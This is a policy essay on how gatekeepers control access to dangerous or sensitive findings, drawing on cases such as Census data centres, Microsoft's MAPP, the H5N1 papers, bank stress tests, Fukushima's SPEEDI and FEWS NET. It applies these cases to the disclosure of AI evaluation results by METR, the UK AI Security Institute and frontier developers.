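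Cases of successful secrecy are especially likely to be missing from such a list. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) tells part of the story of American efforts to track Soviet missiles before 1958. Most of that story is still classified after six or seven decades. Even the CIA's paper on the missile gap has blank passages, including one where it begins to explain what led the agency to correct its estimates in 1961.

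Gaps in the historical record could mislead us in either direction. Historians can't count a hidden mistake as a failure of secrecy if nobody ever noticed it, and if secrecy prevented an attack, the evidence may still be classified. The available records also depend on who chose to release them. Bird and Bird's collection comes from the CIA, and in their account the agency's technology solves the problem.

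We also can't know what more openness would have changed. If Eisenhower had revealed the U-2 in 1958, he might have weakened the claims of a missile gap and exposed Soviet boasts as empty. But the Soviet Union might also have hidden its missiles better, or made the flights politically impossible sooner. Nor can we tell from the atomic agency's files whether earlier publication would have brought a test ban before 1963.

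We know about the St. Louis and Argentina cases largely because people could measure for themselves. If outsiders had been unable to collect teeth or prices, there might be no independent record to compare with the government's claims, and we might not know that anything was wrong. The two cases are therefore a poor basis for concluding that official control over a measurement fails once people start measuring for themselves.

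## Tiered access in practice

Outsiders can't always take their own measurements. Families in St. Louis could collect teeth and Argentine consultants could collect prices, but no outsider can assemble a nation's tax records or repeat a confidential bank examination. In such cases, the holder of the information can still give some outsiders access. Governments and companies have tried this with census records, software flaws, influenza research and bank supervision.

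### Census records in a guarded room

The US Census Bureau holds records on individual people and firms, drawn from its own surveys and from other agencies, including the tax authority. Anyone can use its public statistics and anonymised samples, but privacy protection makes them less informative. The tax authority's statistics division has progressively restricted and distorted its own public files, according to *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021). Most researchers who want to work with the original records have to visit a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure room that the Bureau runs with a university or research institution. *Benefits of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* counts thirty-three of them.

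*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) describes how a researcher gets access to Census Bureau data. She submits a proposal, which officials judge on its merits, feasibility, disclosure risk and benefit to the Bureau. She passes a security check and takes an oath that exposes her to the same penalties as a Bureau employee. She works in a room with cameras and a Census employee present, and the data stay on the Bureau's servers. Before she can take any results out, staff check that the results don't reveal anything about a particular person or firm.

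This account of the procedure doesn't describe any way to appeal. Researchers who find the procedure too burdensome can use other data, and some told Nagaraj and Tranchero that foreign administrative data often have similar advantages and are easier to get. The legal requirement to benefit the Bureau may suit a statistics office, but a similar rule for AI evaluation results would let a developer turn away any evaluator whose findings it expected to dislike.

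The Bureau and its partners opened 31 centres in stages between 1994 and 2019, which created a natural experiment. The National Science Foundation, which helped pay for them, wanted a rough geographic balance, so some strong universities had to wait. Stanford got a centre only in 2010 because nearby Berkeley already had one. Nagaraj and Tranchero followed 10,060 economists who work with data and compared those at universities with a centre to those at universities without one.

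On average, the economists published one paper using the confidential data for every 200 years of their combined careers. Having a centre on campus added slightly more than one paper over that span. It also raised their output in leading journals by about 18%, and policy documents cited more of their work. They became about 9% more likely to write on subjects that suit the data, such as labour and trade, and used methods like difference in differences more often.

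Most of these gains did not depend on using the data directly. When Nagaraj and Tranchero excluded everyone who had done so, the estimated effects on output and citations fell by only 21% to 25%. The remaining gains went to economists who cited research based on the data or had colleagues who used it. Admitting a few people can therefore help many others, as long as those few can publish what they find. Auditors under Illinois' SB 315 won't have that freedom, since developers may redact the auditors' reports.

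The evidence that the centres caused these gains is fairly strong. Output was not already rising before they opened, theorists at the same universities did not benefit, and the universities did not attract more star economists. But publications and citations are only a rough measure of influence, because a policy document can cite a paper without anyone changing a decision because of it.

About 79% of the economists never had a centre at their own institution. Use of the data falls by more than half at 50 miles from a centre, and users more than five miles away mostly have outside grants. Well-funded researchers can avoid the travel by hiring an assistant who takes the oath and does the work in the room. Researchers whose institutions don't help fund a centre usually pay $15,000 to $20,000 a year.

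The admission criteria don't mention prestige, but the burden of getting access still favours researchers who have it. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, found that 589 of 91,570 economics articles used the data. Of those 589, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the top five journals, compared with 38% of the other articles. If AI developers let evaluators read logs only at headquarters, they might exclude small or distant organisations in the same way, even with a fair admission rule.

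Several measures could reduce the burden. In 2019 the Bureau began offering remote access to some projects that don't use tax records, and America's DataHub Consortium's *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (2023) outlines a pilot to fund users from underserved institutions. *It does what it says on the tin* (2026) describes artificial data sets with the same structure as the confidential ones, which let newcomers plan a study and write their code before they gain access. It also notes that the people in charge of such data decide how widely to release them based partly on possible damage to the agency's reputation. It would be worrying if a company applied that criterion to embarrassing results about its own product.

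Outsiders can study who gets access because they can see which projects the Bureau approved. Nagaraj and colleagues first obtained the list through a freedom of information request, and the Bureau now posts a regularly updated version online. Neither of their papers was designed to look for leaks.

### Software flaws two weeks early

When Microsoft learns of a flaw in its software, it needs time to write a patch. Security firms can protect customers in the meantime if they know what an attack would look like. Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected firms about flaws in advance through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Members sign a confidentiality agreement and typically get the details two weeks before the monthly patches come out, according to *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025), an anonymous blog post. The details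 have included proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

Like an AI developer, Microsoft controls access to dangerous information about its own product. Its partners need much of the detail an attacker would want. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking and named the firm publicly, as Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* recounts.

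A more serious case followed in July 2025, when hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to attack organisations that ran it on their own servers. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the hackers compromised more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Microsoft attributed the attacks to groups linked to China and investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked details of the flaws. The timing was suspicious because, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*, attackers began probing servers on 7 July, only hours after some members had received the details.

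But the timing doesn't prove that a member leaked. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking competition in May, so other people already knew about it, and attackers sometimes find flaws themselves. After the inquiry had begun, Paganini (2025) wrote in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* that people believed a leak was involved, not that Microsoft had found one.

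Microsoft nevertheless changed the rules in August. Paganini reports that firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code. This creates a new tier within the programme, based on the laws a firm must obey, not its conduct. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, presents the change as a response to China's repeated use of flaws in Microsoft products.

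A rule based on firms' legal duties to disclose what they know covers even honest firms that may have to comply, and Microsoft can apply it without proving that a firm leaked. But the rule restricts firms that have kept every secret, and their customers may get weaker protection as a result. It also wouldn't stop a leak from a member in a country without such duties.

Microsoft writes the programme's rules, chooses its members, investigates suspected leaks and decides the penalties. None of the accounts above mentions an outside body that a restricted member could appeal to. Customers of firms outside the programme have even less influence, although they bear much of the risk. If a member leaks, attackers can learn of a flaw before these customers have a patch or a security product that recognises the attack.

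The programme does limit how long most of its information stays secret. Once Microsoft releases a patch, everyone can learn that the flaw exists and fix it. Members have a head start of about two weeks, compared with the months that Kokotajlo guessed for frontier AI capabilities.

### The influenza papers

In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. Both groups had made forms of the virus that could spread between ferrets, which suggested that natural strains might one day spread easily among people. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, whether the journals should publish the work.

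In December the board proposed two tiers of access. Everyone would learn the general conclusions, but only selected scientists and health officials would get the methods and other details that might help someone copy the experiments. The government announced that it was working on secure access for people with "a legitimate need", according to official statements reproduced in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The board's advice was not binding, but CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reports that the journals said they would follow it if those people could get the details.

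There was no system for giving them the details. The president's science adviser, John Holdren, later explained that the government had never needed one because the board had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reports that he also described serious legal and procedural obstacles to setting one up in time.

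In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of the two papers under tight security. They could not agree on who should qualify for access, which organisation should decide, or how laboratories worldwide would keep the details confidential. Some also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, since the methods weren't new. The group concluded that redaction would not work for these papers.

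The attempt to restrict the papers had also made them harder to share with foreign experts. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that export controls normally exempt basic research, but only if scientists share it openly. Once the bird flu researchers agreed to limit distribution, American and Dutch controls applied. Officials needed special licences to show the papers to foreign experts at the board's next meeting. Those experts could read only printed copies, which they had to return.

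At that meeting in late March, the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. Board member Michael Imperiale told the reporter that officials had ruled out sharing the details with only some people, so the board had to choose between full publication and none.

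NSABB's own report, *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), gives different reasons for the reversal. The majority no longer thought the revised papers would allow misuse in the near term. They expected the information to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and they feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation. Six members thought Fouchier's paper could still directly help someone misuse the research. The new evidence and the lack of a secure sharing system both favoured publication, so we can't tell whether the board would have kept its original plan if such a system had existed.

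One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) describes the letter, which leaked. Even if he was wrong, officials can influence an independent committee by choosing what it hears. The published votes and the minority's written reasons at least let outsiders see that the experts disagreed.

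The process had no formal appeal, but the authors got something similar when they presented new data, revised their papers and answered the board's questions before it voted again. Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* that the US government accepted the board's new advice in April.

Fouchier still had to deal with the Dutch government, which insisted that he needed an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman mentioned a possible prison sentence of up to six years. The government eventually granted a permit, and he published. He also challenged the requirement in court, and The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* notes that an appeal court annulled an earlier ruling that had favoured the government.

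Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating would have depended on the selected tier for information that could help protect their people. They had some bargaining power, because researchers elsewhere needed virus samples from those countries. A 2011 agreement among WHO members treats sharing viruses and sharing the resulting benefits as equally important. AI developers don't need anything comparable from most of the hospitals or governments their models might endanger, so those outsiders have less to bargain with.

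### Bank ratings and stress tests

American bank supervisors keep one kind of result secret and publish another. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on areas such as capital, loans and management. The bank's directors and its supervisors know the rating, but the bank is not allowed to share it with depositors or investors. The Federal Reserve also estimates what each of the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and it publishes each bank's results.

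The usual argument for keeping ratings secret is that publishing a poor one could itself cause the bank to fail. If depositors learn that a bank with a repairable problem has fallen to a rating of 4, they may all withdraw their money at once, and the bank might collapse. Secrecy may also encourage banks to be frank with examiners.

Publishing information can also make insurance impossible. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose ten banks know that one of them will lose 100, but not which one. If each agrees to contribute 10, the bank that takes the loss will survive. If a supervisor names that bank before they agree, the other nine have no reason to contribute.

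Secrecy also protects supervisors who make mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve published its ratings and letters the following month, which let outsiders judge the supervisors' work but came too late for them to protect themselves. Earlier publication might have forced the bank to fix its problems, or it might have started the run sooner.

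The case for publishing stress tests is strongest when investors already fear that banks may fail. In 2009 they could not tell which large American banks were sound. The government tested 19 of them and announced that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. It had also promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. Without that promise, publishing bad results would have been much riskier.

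Publishing test results also lets outsiders check the tester. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the European stress test of July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. Because the result was public, anyone could easily see that the test had missed something important.

A rating includes an examiner's opinion of a bank's managers, while a stress test applies the same hypothetical recession to every bank, which makes its results easier to compare and publish. AI developers could similarly publish scores on a common test while keeping some of their staff's frank comments private. The danger of a bank run seems to be a weaker reason for secrecy when applied to AI, because a model doesn't become more dangerous when customers stop using it.

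A bank can appeal its rating, but officials at the same agency hear the appeal. Depositors have no such right, because they don't know there is a rating to dispute. Banks have also objected to secrecy in the stress tests. Industry groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, partly because it kept its loss models confidential, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish them. Publishing a model lets outsiders find its mistakes, but it also lets banks buy assets whose losses the model underestimates. Publishing AI test questions has a similar drawback, because developers can train their models to do well on those questions.

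Leaks have occurred in bank supervision too. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs banker obtained confidential supervisory documents from an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where he had previously worked. Goldman later paid state and federal regulators more than $86 million.

### What made gatekeepers easier to challenge

| | Admission criteria | Who decides | Public record | End of secrecy |
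|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research data centres | published | Census Bureau | list of projects | findings come out after review; records stay closed |
| MAPP | set by Microsoft; national law matters since 2025 | Microsoft | one expulsion announced in 2012 | usually when the patch comes out |
| H5N1 plan | "legitimate need", not defined | US officials, with outside advice; Dutch officials for exports | votes and reasons | no date set |
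| Bank ratings | fixed by law and regulation | the bank's supervisors | none for the public | no date set |
| Stress tests | results open to all | Federal Reserve | results for each bank | yearly publication |

Published criteria help an excluded person only if they are specific enough for that person to contest the decision. A rejected economist can ask which part of her proposal failed, and a Chinese security firm knows which legal duty led to its loss of access to the code. A scientist judged to have no "legitimate need" for the influenza data could hardly have contested that, because nobody had defined the term. The US government's choice of trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 raises the same question of whether the criteria are specific enough.

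Several gatekeepers are useful mainly if each can release information or demand another review. The disagreement over the influenza papers became public because many people took part and some objected. But the Dutch government could delay Fouchier's paper even after the Americans had approved it. Adding a gatekeeper makes secrecy more likely if a developer, a regulator and an evaluator must all agree before anyone publishes an AI result, and less likely if any of them may publish the headline finding alone, though in that case it also makes dangerous mistakes more likely.

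Researchers used the Census Bureau's public list to show how unevenly access was spread. A private log of which member opened which file, and when, could help Microsoft narrow the search for a leaker, but outsiders couldn't use it to judge whether Microsoft treats its members fairly. A system of reporting tiers for AI would probably need both a public and a private log, with the public one delayed or shortened if the recipients' names were sensitive.

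When restrictions on access have an expiry date, outsiders get the information without having to persuade anyone to release it. Members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) normally lose the advantage of early access to vulnerability details on patch day, and regulators publish stress-test results every year, even when a bank dislikes them. Supervisors' confidential bank ratings have no release date, and Silicon Valley Bank's became public only because the bank failed.

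Four cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. Only the research data centres have a comparison group, and that comparison measured the effect of access, not of the Bureau's published criteria or list of projects. The systems also differ in what they protect. A software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once most customers have installed the patch, so an expiry date is easy to set, but instructions for making a virus more contagious may stay dangerous for decades. MAPP may have an end date because it covers software flaws, in which case copying that date for a biological test result would be a mistake.

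## Public warning systems in practice

Tiered access can keep dangerous details with a few people, but everyone in danger may still need the main finding, and soon enough to do something about it. Governments run public warning systems for this purpose. A flood warning, for example, has five steps:

1. Measurement. A gauge records the height of a river.
2. Threshold. Engineers have decided in advance that four metres is dangerous.
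3. Decision to warn. A duty officer sees a reading of 4.1 metres and decides whether to believe it.
4. Message. The officer sends residents a text that explains where the water will rise and which roads to use.
5. Response. Residents leave, if they have transport and somewhere to go.

Anyone who controls one step can stop the warning, even if the other four work. A government might stop paying for the gauge or stop others from reading it. It might set no threshold, so the officer has to argue for each warning, or it might require a minister's permission before the officer sends anything. The message might go only to other officials. A clear and timely warning does little for residents if the government has cancelled the buses.

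### Radiation forecasts at Fukushima

Japan built SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, to forecast where radiation from a damaged nuclear plant would go and so help people evacuate. A body under the science ministry ran it. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down. Staff soon had forecasts, but the government didn't publish any until 23 March.

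Part of the trouble was that the system meant to supply data from the plant failed right after the accident, according to the Japanese government's report to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Staff therefore ran SPEEDI with assumed figures for the amount of radioactive material escaping. Such a forecast can't predict how large a dose people will receive, but it can show which way the wind is likely to carry the material. *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data* reports that the ministry passed the results to other ministries and agencies, as the disaster plan required.

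The government then did not release the forecasts to the public until 23 March. The Japan Times' *Ministry hid data on fallout from public* (2012) reports that, according to an internal memo, senior politicians and officials at the ministry decided on 15 March that the forecasts "could by no means be released to the public". A ministry official denied that they had made such a decision and called the memo inaccurate. Goshi Hosono, then one of the prime minister's closest advisers, gave a different explanation in New York Times reporting carried by Bellona (2011). He said that the data were incomplete and inaccurate, and that he first saw them on the day they were released.

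The delay affected people who were already fleeing, some of whom went to places with more radiation than those they had left, according to The Japan Times' *SPEEDI report deepens suspicions* (2012). *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation*, by Ogawa, Kihara and So, describes the village of Iitate, where SPEEDI had predicted heavy contamination. On 16 March a resident named Kanno went to the village's emergency headquarters and demanded an evacuation. The official in charge answered only that the central government had sent no instructions. Kanno later accused the central government of hiding the data to limit its own responsibility. Nobody has proved this motive, but the village might have acted sooner if it had seen the forecast.

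Inquiries disagreed about how much the SPEEDI forecasts could have helped. The government's investigation committee, the government's report to the IAEA and a private commission all concluded that officials should have used SPEEDI actively in the evacuation. NAIIC, the commission appointed by Japan's parliament, thought the forecasts were of limited use for evacuation decisions. Its doubt seems most convincing when applied to drawing evacuation zones, since nobody knew how much radiation would escape or when. It is a weaker reason to withhold the likely wind direction from people who had already decided to leave.

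The ministry's own review, published in July 2012, could not establish whether officials had discussed disclosing the forecasts for use in evacuation. If they never did, the main problem was that no one was required to decide whether to disclose them.

Residents also began to measure radiation themselves. Within days of the accident, volunteers formed Safecast. They built Geiger counters that record their location, mounted them on cars, and published the readings for anyone to use. People could then compare official figures with readings from their own streets. But a Geiger counter detects only radiation that has already arrived, so it couldn't have replaced a forecast for people choosing an escape route.

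Citizens' measurements can also be correct but misleading. In October 2011, residents of Setagaya, in Tokyo, found a patch of street with surprisingly high radiation. The radiation came from old bottles of radium under the floor of a house, not from Fukushima. Officials had to investigate to find the source, so the residents' readings were most useful when combined with other people's expertise.

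### A nuclear-test network and tsunamis

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) operates a worldwide network of instruments that can detect secret nuclear explosions. The instruments also record earthquakes, including those that cause tsunamis. At workshops in London, Berlin and Sopron, member states had discussed sharing the data more widely, for example to warn aircraft about volcanic eruptions. According to the Arms Control Association, these discussions had made little progress by 26 December 2004, when a tsunami in the Indian Ocean killed about 227,000 people in 14 countries.

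Some CTBTO members feared that sharing its data would compromise their confidentiality, and they wanted a narrow reading of the treaty. *Transmission of raw waveform data* (2015) recounts that the members nevertheless agreed to send continuous real-time data to tsunami warning centres. Centres in Australia, Hawaii, Japan and Malaysia received the data as a test before governments signed formal arrangements, according to CTBTO's *New tsunami arrangements*. By September 2025, 21 national centres in 20 countries were receiving the data, Aliaga (2025) reports in *The 15th anniversary of the 'Tsunami Agreement' between UNESCO and CTBTO*. A centre must be recognised by UNESCO before it can join.

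This is a form of tiered access. Recognised centres get the raw data for one purpose, and the public gets the warnings they issue. The states that worried about confidentiality could accept this more easily than full publication.

CTBTO's *Tsunami early warning* claims that the organization's data arrive up to three minutes earlier than some other sources' data and helped warning centres alert Japan's neighbours quickly in 2011. This gain is useful because regional systems take 10 to 20 minutes to issue a warning after detecting an earthquake, according to TRT World's *From disaster to detection*. It may still not be enough for people close to the epicentre, who have very little time to escape.

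The CTBTO's data alone would probably not have saved many people in 2004. The Indian Ocean had no regional warning system, so even a scientist with a perfect measurement would have had trouble getting a message to the beaches. Governments also had to build a way to get warnings from scientists to the public. The case shows that the obstacle to sharing the data was mostly political, since the CTBTO's *Seismic shift* confirms that the network was good at tsunami warnings even though nobody had designed it for them. Less encouragingly, the members agreed to share the data only after so many people had died.

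### Famine warnings with one funder

The United States created the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after a famine in Ethiopia. Its analysts use crop reports, market data and satellite images to predict where people will go hungry, often more than six months ahead. Aid groups can then send food before a crisis becomes a famine. The forecasts are public, unlike SPEEDI's, which did not reach evacuees. However, FEWS NET depends on one government for its funding.

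The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid about $64 million for the warning system FEWS NET in 2024, according to federal records cited by Michigan Public (2025). Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, compared this kind of cost with the $15 billion a year that the United States spent on humanitarian aid. The $64 million was less than half of one percent of that.

In January 2025 President Trump froze most foreign aid. *A US-run system alerts the world to famines* (Kent, 2025) reported that the system, FEWS NET, had no money to pay its staff, and that its website and large data archive were offline. According to *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom* (Emanuel, 2025), FEWS NET had never gone offline before in its 40-year history, and many employees kept working informally while it was down. It returned after about six months. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's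 flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that the State Department would take over its management.

FEWS NET states on its website that its information is not official US government information and does not represent the government's views, but this independence does not protect its coverage. In summer 2026 it stopped updating its page on Somalia, where 6.5 million people faced acute food insecurity. It also left Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan out of its August outlook, after the United States had cut aid to all three. In NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official, argued that the administration didn't want its own warning system to document the damage its cuts had done. The State Department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, cost and other factors.

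After the Rockefeller Foundation and others objected, the State Department told NPR on 31 August that reporting on the three countries would resume in September. We can't be sure the objections caused the change, but they were possible because FEWS NET publishes on a regular schedule, so Konyndyk could see a grey outline on the map where Somalia's forecast should have been. Evacuees at Fukushima had no comparable way to notice that a forecast was missing. A visible gap may still go unfilled, as with Gaza, on which FEWS NET had published nothing since autumn 2025.

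Other organisations also measure hunger. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which the United Nations uses, and the World Food Programme's HungerMap kept running, but aid workers told NPR that FEWS NET was the best source for their work. The other systems therefore only partly made up for its loss.

A working forecast also does little good without food to send. Early in the 2025 shutdown, the food security expert Daniel Maxwell told Kent that the freeze on food aid was doing more harm than the loss of FEWS NET. Konyndyk estimated in 2026 that the World Food Programme was feeding 350,000 Somalis a month on half rations, down from about 2 million when it had more American money. The United States controlled both the main forecast and much of the response, so one policy change weakened both.

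### How often an alarm is right

People who control the decision to warn often say they fear false alarms. This fear can be reasonable even when the test is good. Suppose 2% of AI models cross some danger line, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 73% of the flags would then be false alarms.

Suppose 200 out of 10,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 safe ones. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. Safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that a 5% error rate on them produces most of the alarms.

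Suppose a second evaluator runs an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's. It will flag 162 of the 180 dangerous models that the first test flagged, but only about 25 of the 490 safe ones. About 87% of the models that both tests flag are dangerous.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models flagged, of 200 | Safe models flagged, of 9,800 | Share of alarms that are right |
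|---|---|---|---|
| The first test flags the model | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Both tests flag it | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| At least one test flags it | 198 | about 956 | 17% |

A second evaluator changes who has power over the decision. With only one evaluator, a developer that dismisses every alarm will be right 73% of the time, so it can easily defend itself. If it dismisses alarms on which two evaluators agree, it will be wrong 87% of the time, and its board or a regulator can reasonably demand an explanation.

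Acting only when both tests raise an alarm would miss 38 of the 200 dangerous models, compared with 20 for the first test alone. Ignoring a single alarm because it is probably false would also be a mistake. If delaying a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 10, releasing a model after one alarm has an expected harm of about 2.7 units, while delaying it has an expected harm of less than 1. A sensible rule might be to pause the release after the first alarm, run the second test, and save the most expensive measures for cases where both tests raise an alarm. If the second test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to just under 4%.

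All this depends on the second test being independent. If the second evaluator borrows some of the first one's tasks and so repeats half of the false alarms, an alarm from both is right only about 40% of the time. If she repeats all of them, the figure stays at 27%. In the invented network test, a second evaluator who reused the simulated networks would have found the same crashed servers. Several evaluators who rely on the developer's tasks may therefore add less than one who builds her own.

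The percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 20% of models crossed the line, a single alarm would be right about 82% of the time. As models become more capable, more of them will probably cross any fixed line, so an alarm from a single evaluator will deserve more trust.

### METR's and the UK institute's public series

The nearest equivalents in AI are organisations that test many models over time and publish the results. METR's best-known series measures the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

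To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. On tasks of roughly that length, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

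The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models and covered chemistry, biology and the strength of safeguards as well as hacking. It reported that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024.

Both series provide measurements but lack most of the later steps in a warning system. Neither has a public threshold at which someone must issue a warning, and neither organisation can order a response. A proposed clearinghouse for reports of dual-use AI capabilities would partly fill this gap. For now, a hospital that reads about a longer time horizon still has to work out for itself whether it is in danger.

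The results are also not very current. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. METR added GPT-5 in the month the model was released but took about two months to add GPT-5.2. As of mid-August 2026, it had last added a model on 8 May and had no figures for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. The UK institute's trends reports can be a year apart, though it publishes shorter studies in between. Neither series regularly informs the public about models that companies use only internally.

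A model can also become too capable for the test. METR said in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that it expected to change its methods again to keep up. A month later it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to show where the model's ability ended.

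The range becomes so wide because the estimate extends beyond the longest tasks in the test. Suppose those tasks take 16 hours and a model succeeds at 80% of them, so its odds of success are four to one. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, the model would succeed half the time at 64 hours. If they fall to a quarter with each doubling, it would succeed half the time at 32 hours. Without tasks that long, the test can't show which estimate is right.

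In May 2026 METR began to warn that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published results from a suite with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If horizons double every four months, they roughly triple over that gap. A river gauge that stops at five metres is adequate if floods begin at four. METR's series has no such danger threshold, so during those months a reading at the top of the scale left outsiders unsure how worried to be.

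Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one working week on the new suite, according to reporting by The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

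On METR's tests, the best models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person about forty hours. By comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's own agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

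These criticisms are good reasons not to treat the horizon as a measure of all work, but they are weaker reasons to ignore a danger such as hacking, where many tasks, like METR's, have a clear goal that a computer can check. OpenAI's data also come from a company with an interest in how people see its models. Because METR and OpenAI test different things, their results together don't provide the second, independent test in the calculation above.

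METR depends on developers for access to anything beyond public models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal.

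The headline finding became public and caused considerable alarm, but outsiders could not test it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. That access still depends on company policy, so Anthropic could withdraw it, much as the US government withdrew FEWS NET's funding.

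## Audits of disclosure by AI developers

When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's findings, outsiders at least knew that something was missing. It is harder to tell how much developers leave out across the industry. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing what many companies publish with a standard. They have graded safety policies, reviewed published test results, and scored companies' overall openness about their models.

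### Promises about results

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks, or published safety policies, of twelve companies. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores with the framework passages they relied on, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

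Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything new.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
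| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies got some of their lowest scores on information that outsiders need to interpret a headline finding. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The developer in the invented network test did better, because it decided in advance that half of the eight hard networks was too many. If it had promised only to avoid "severe" cyber risk, an evaluator who found the crashed servers could not have shown that the model crossed the threshold.

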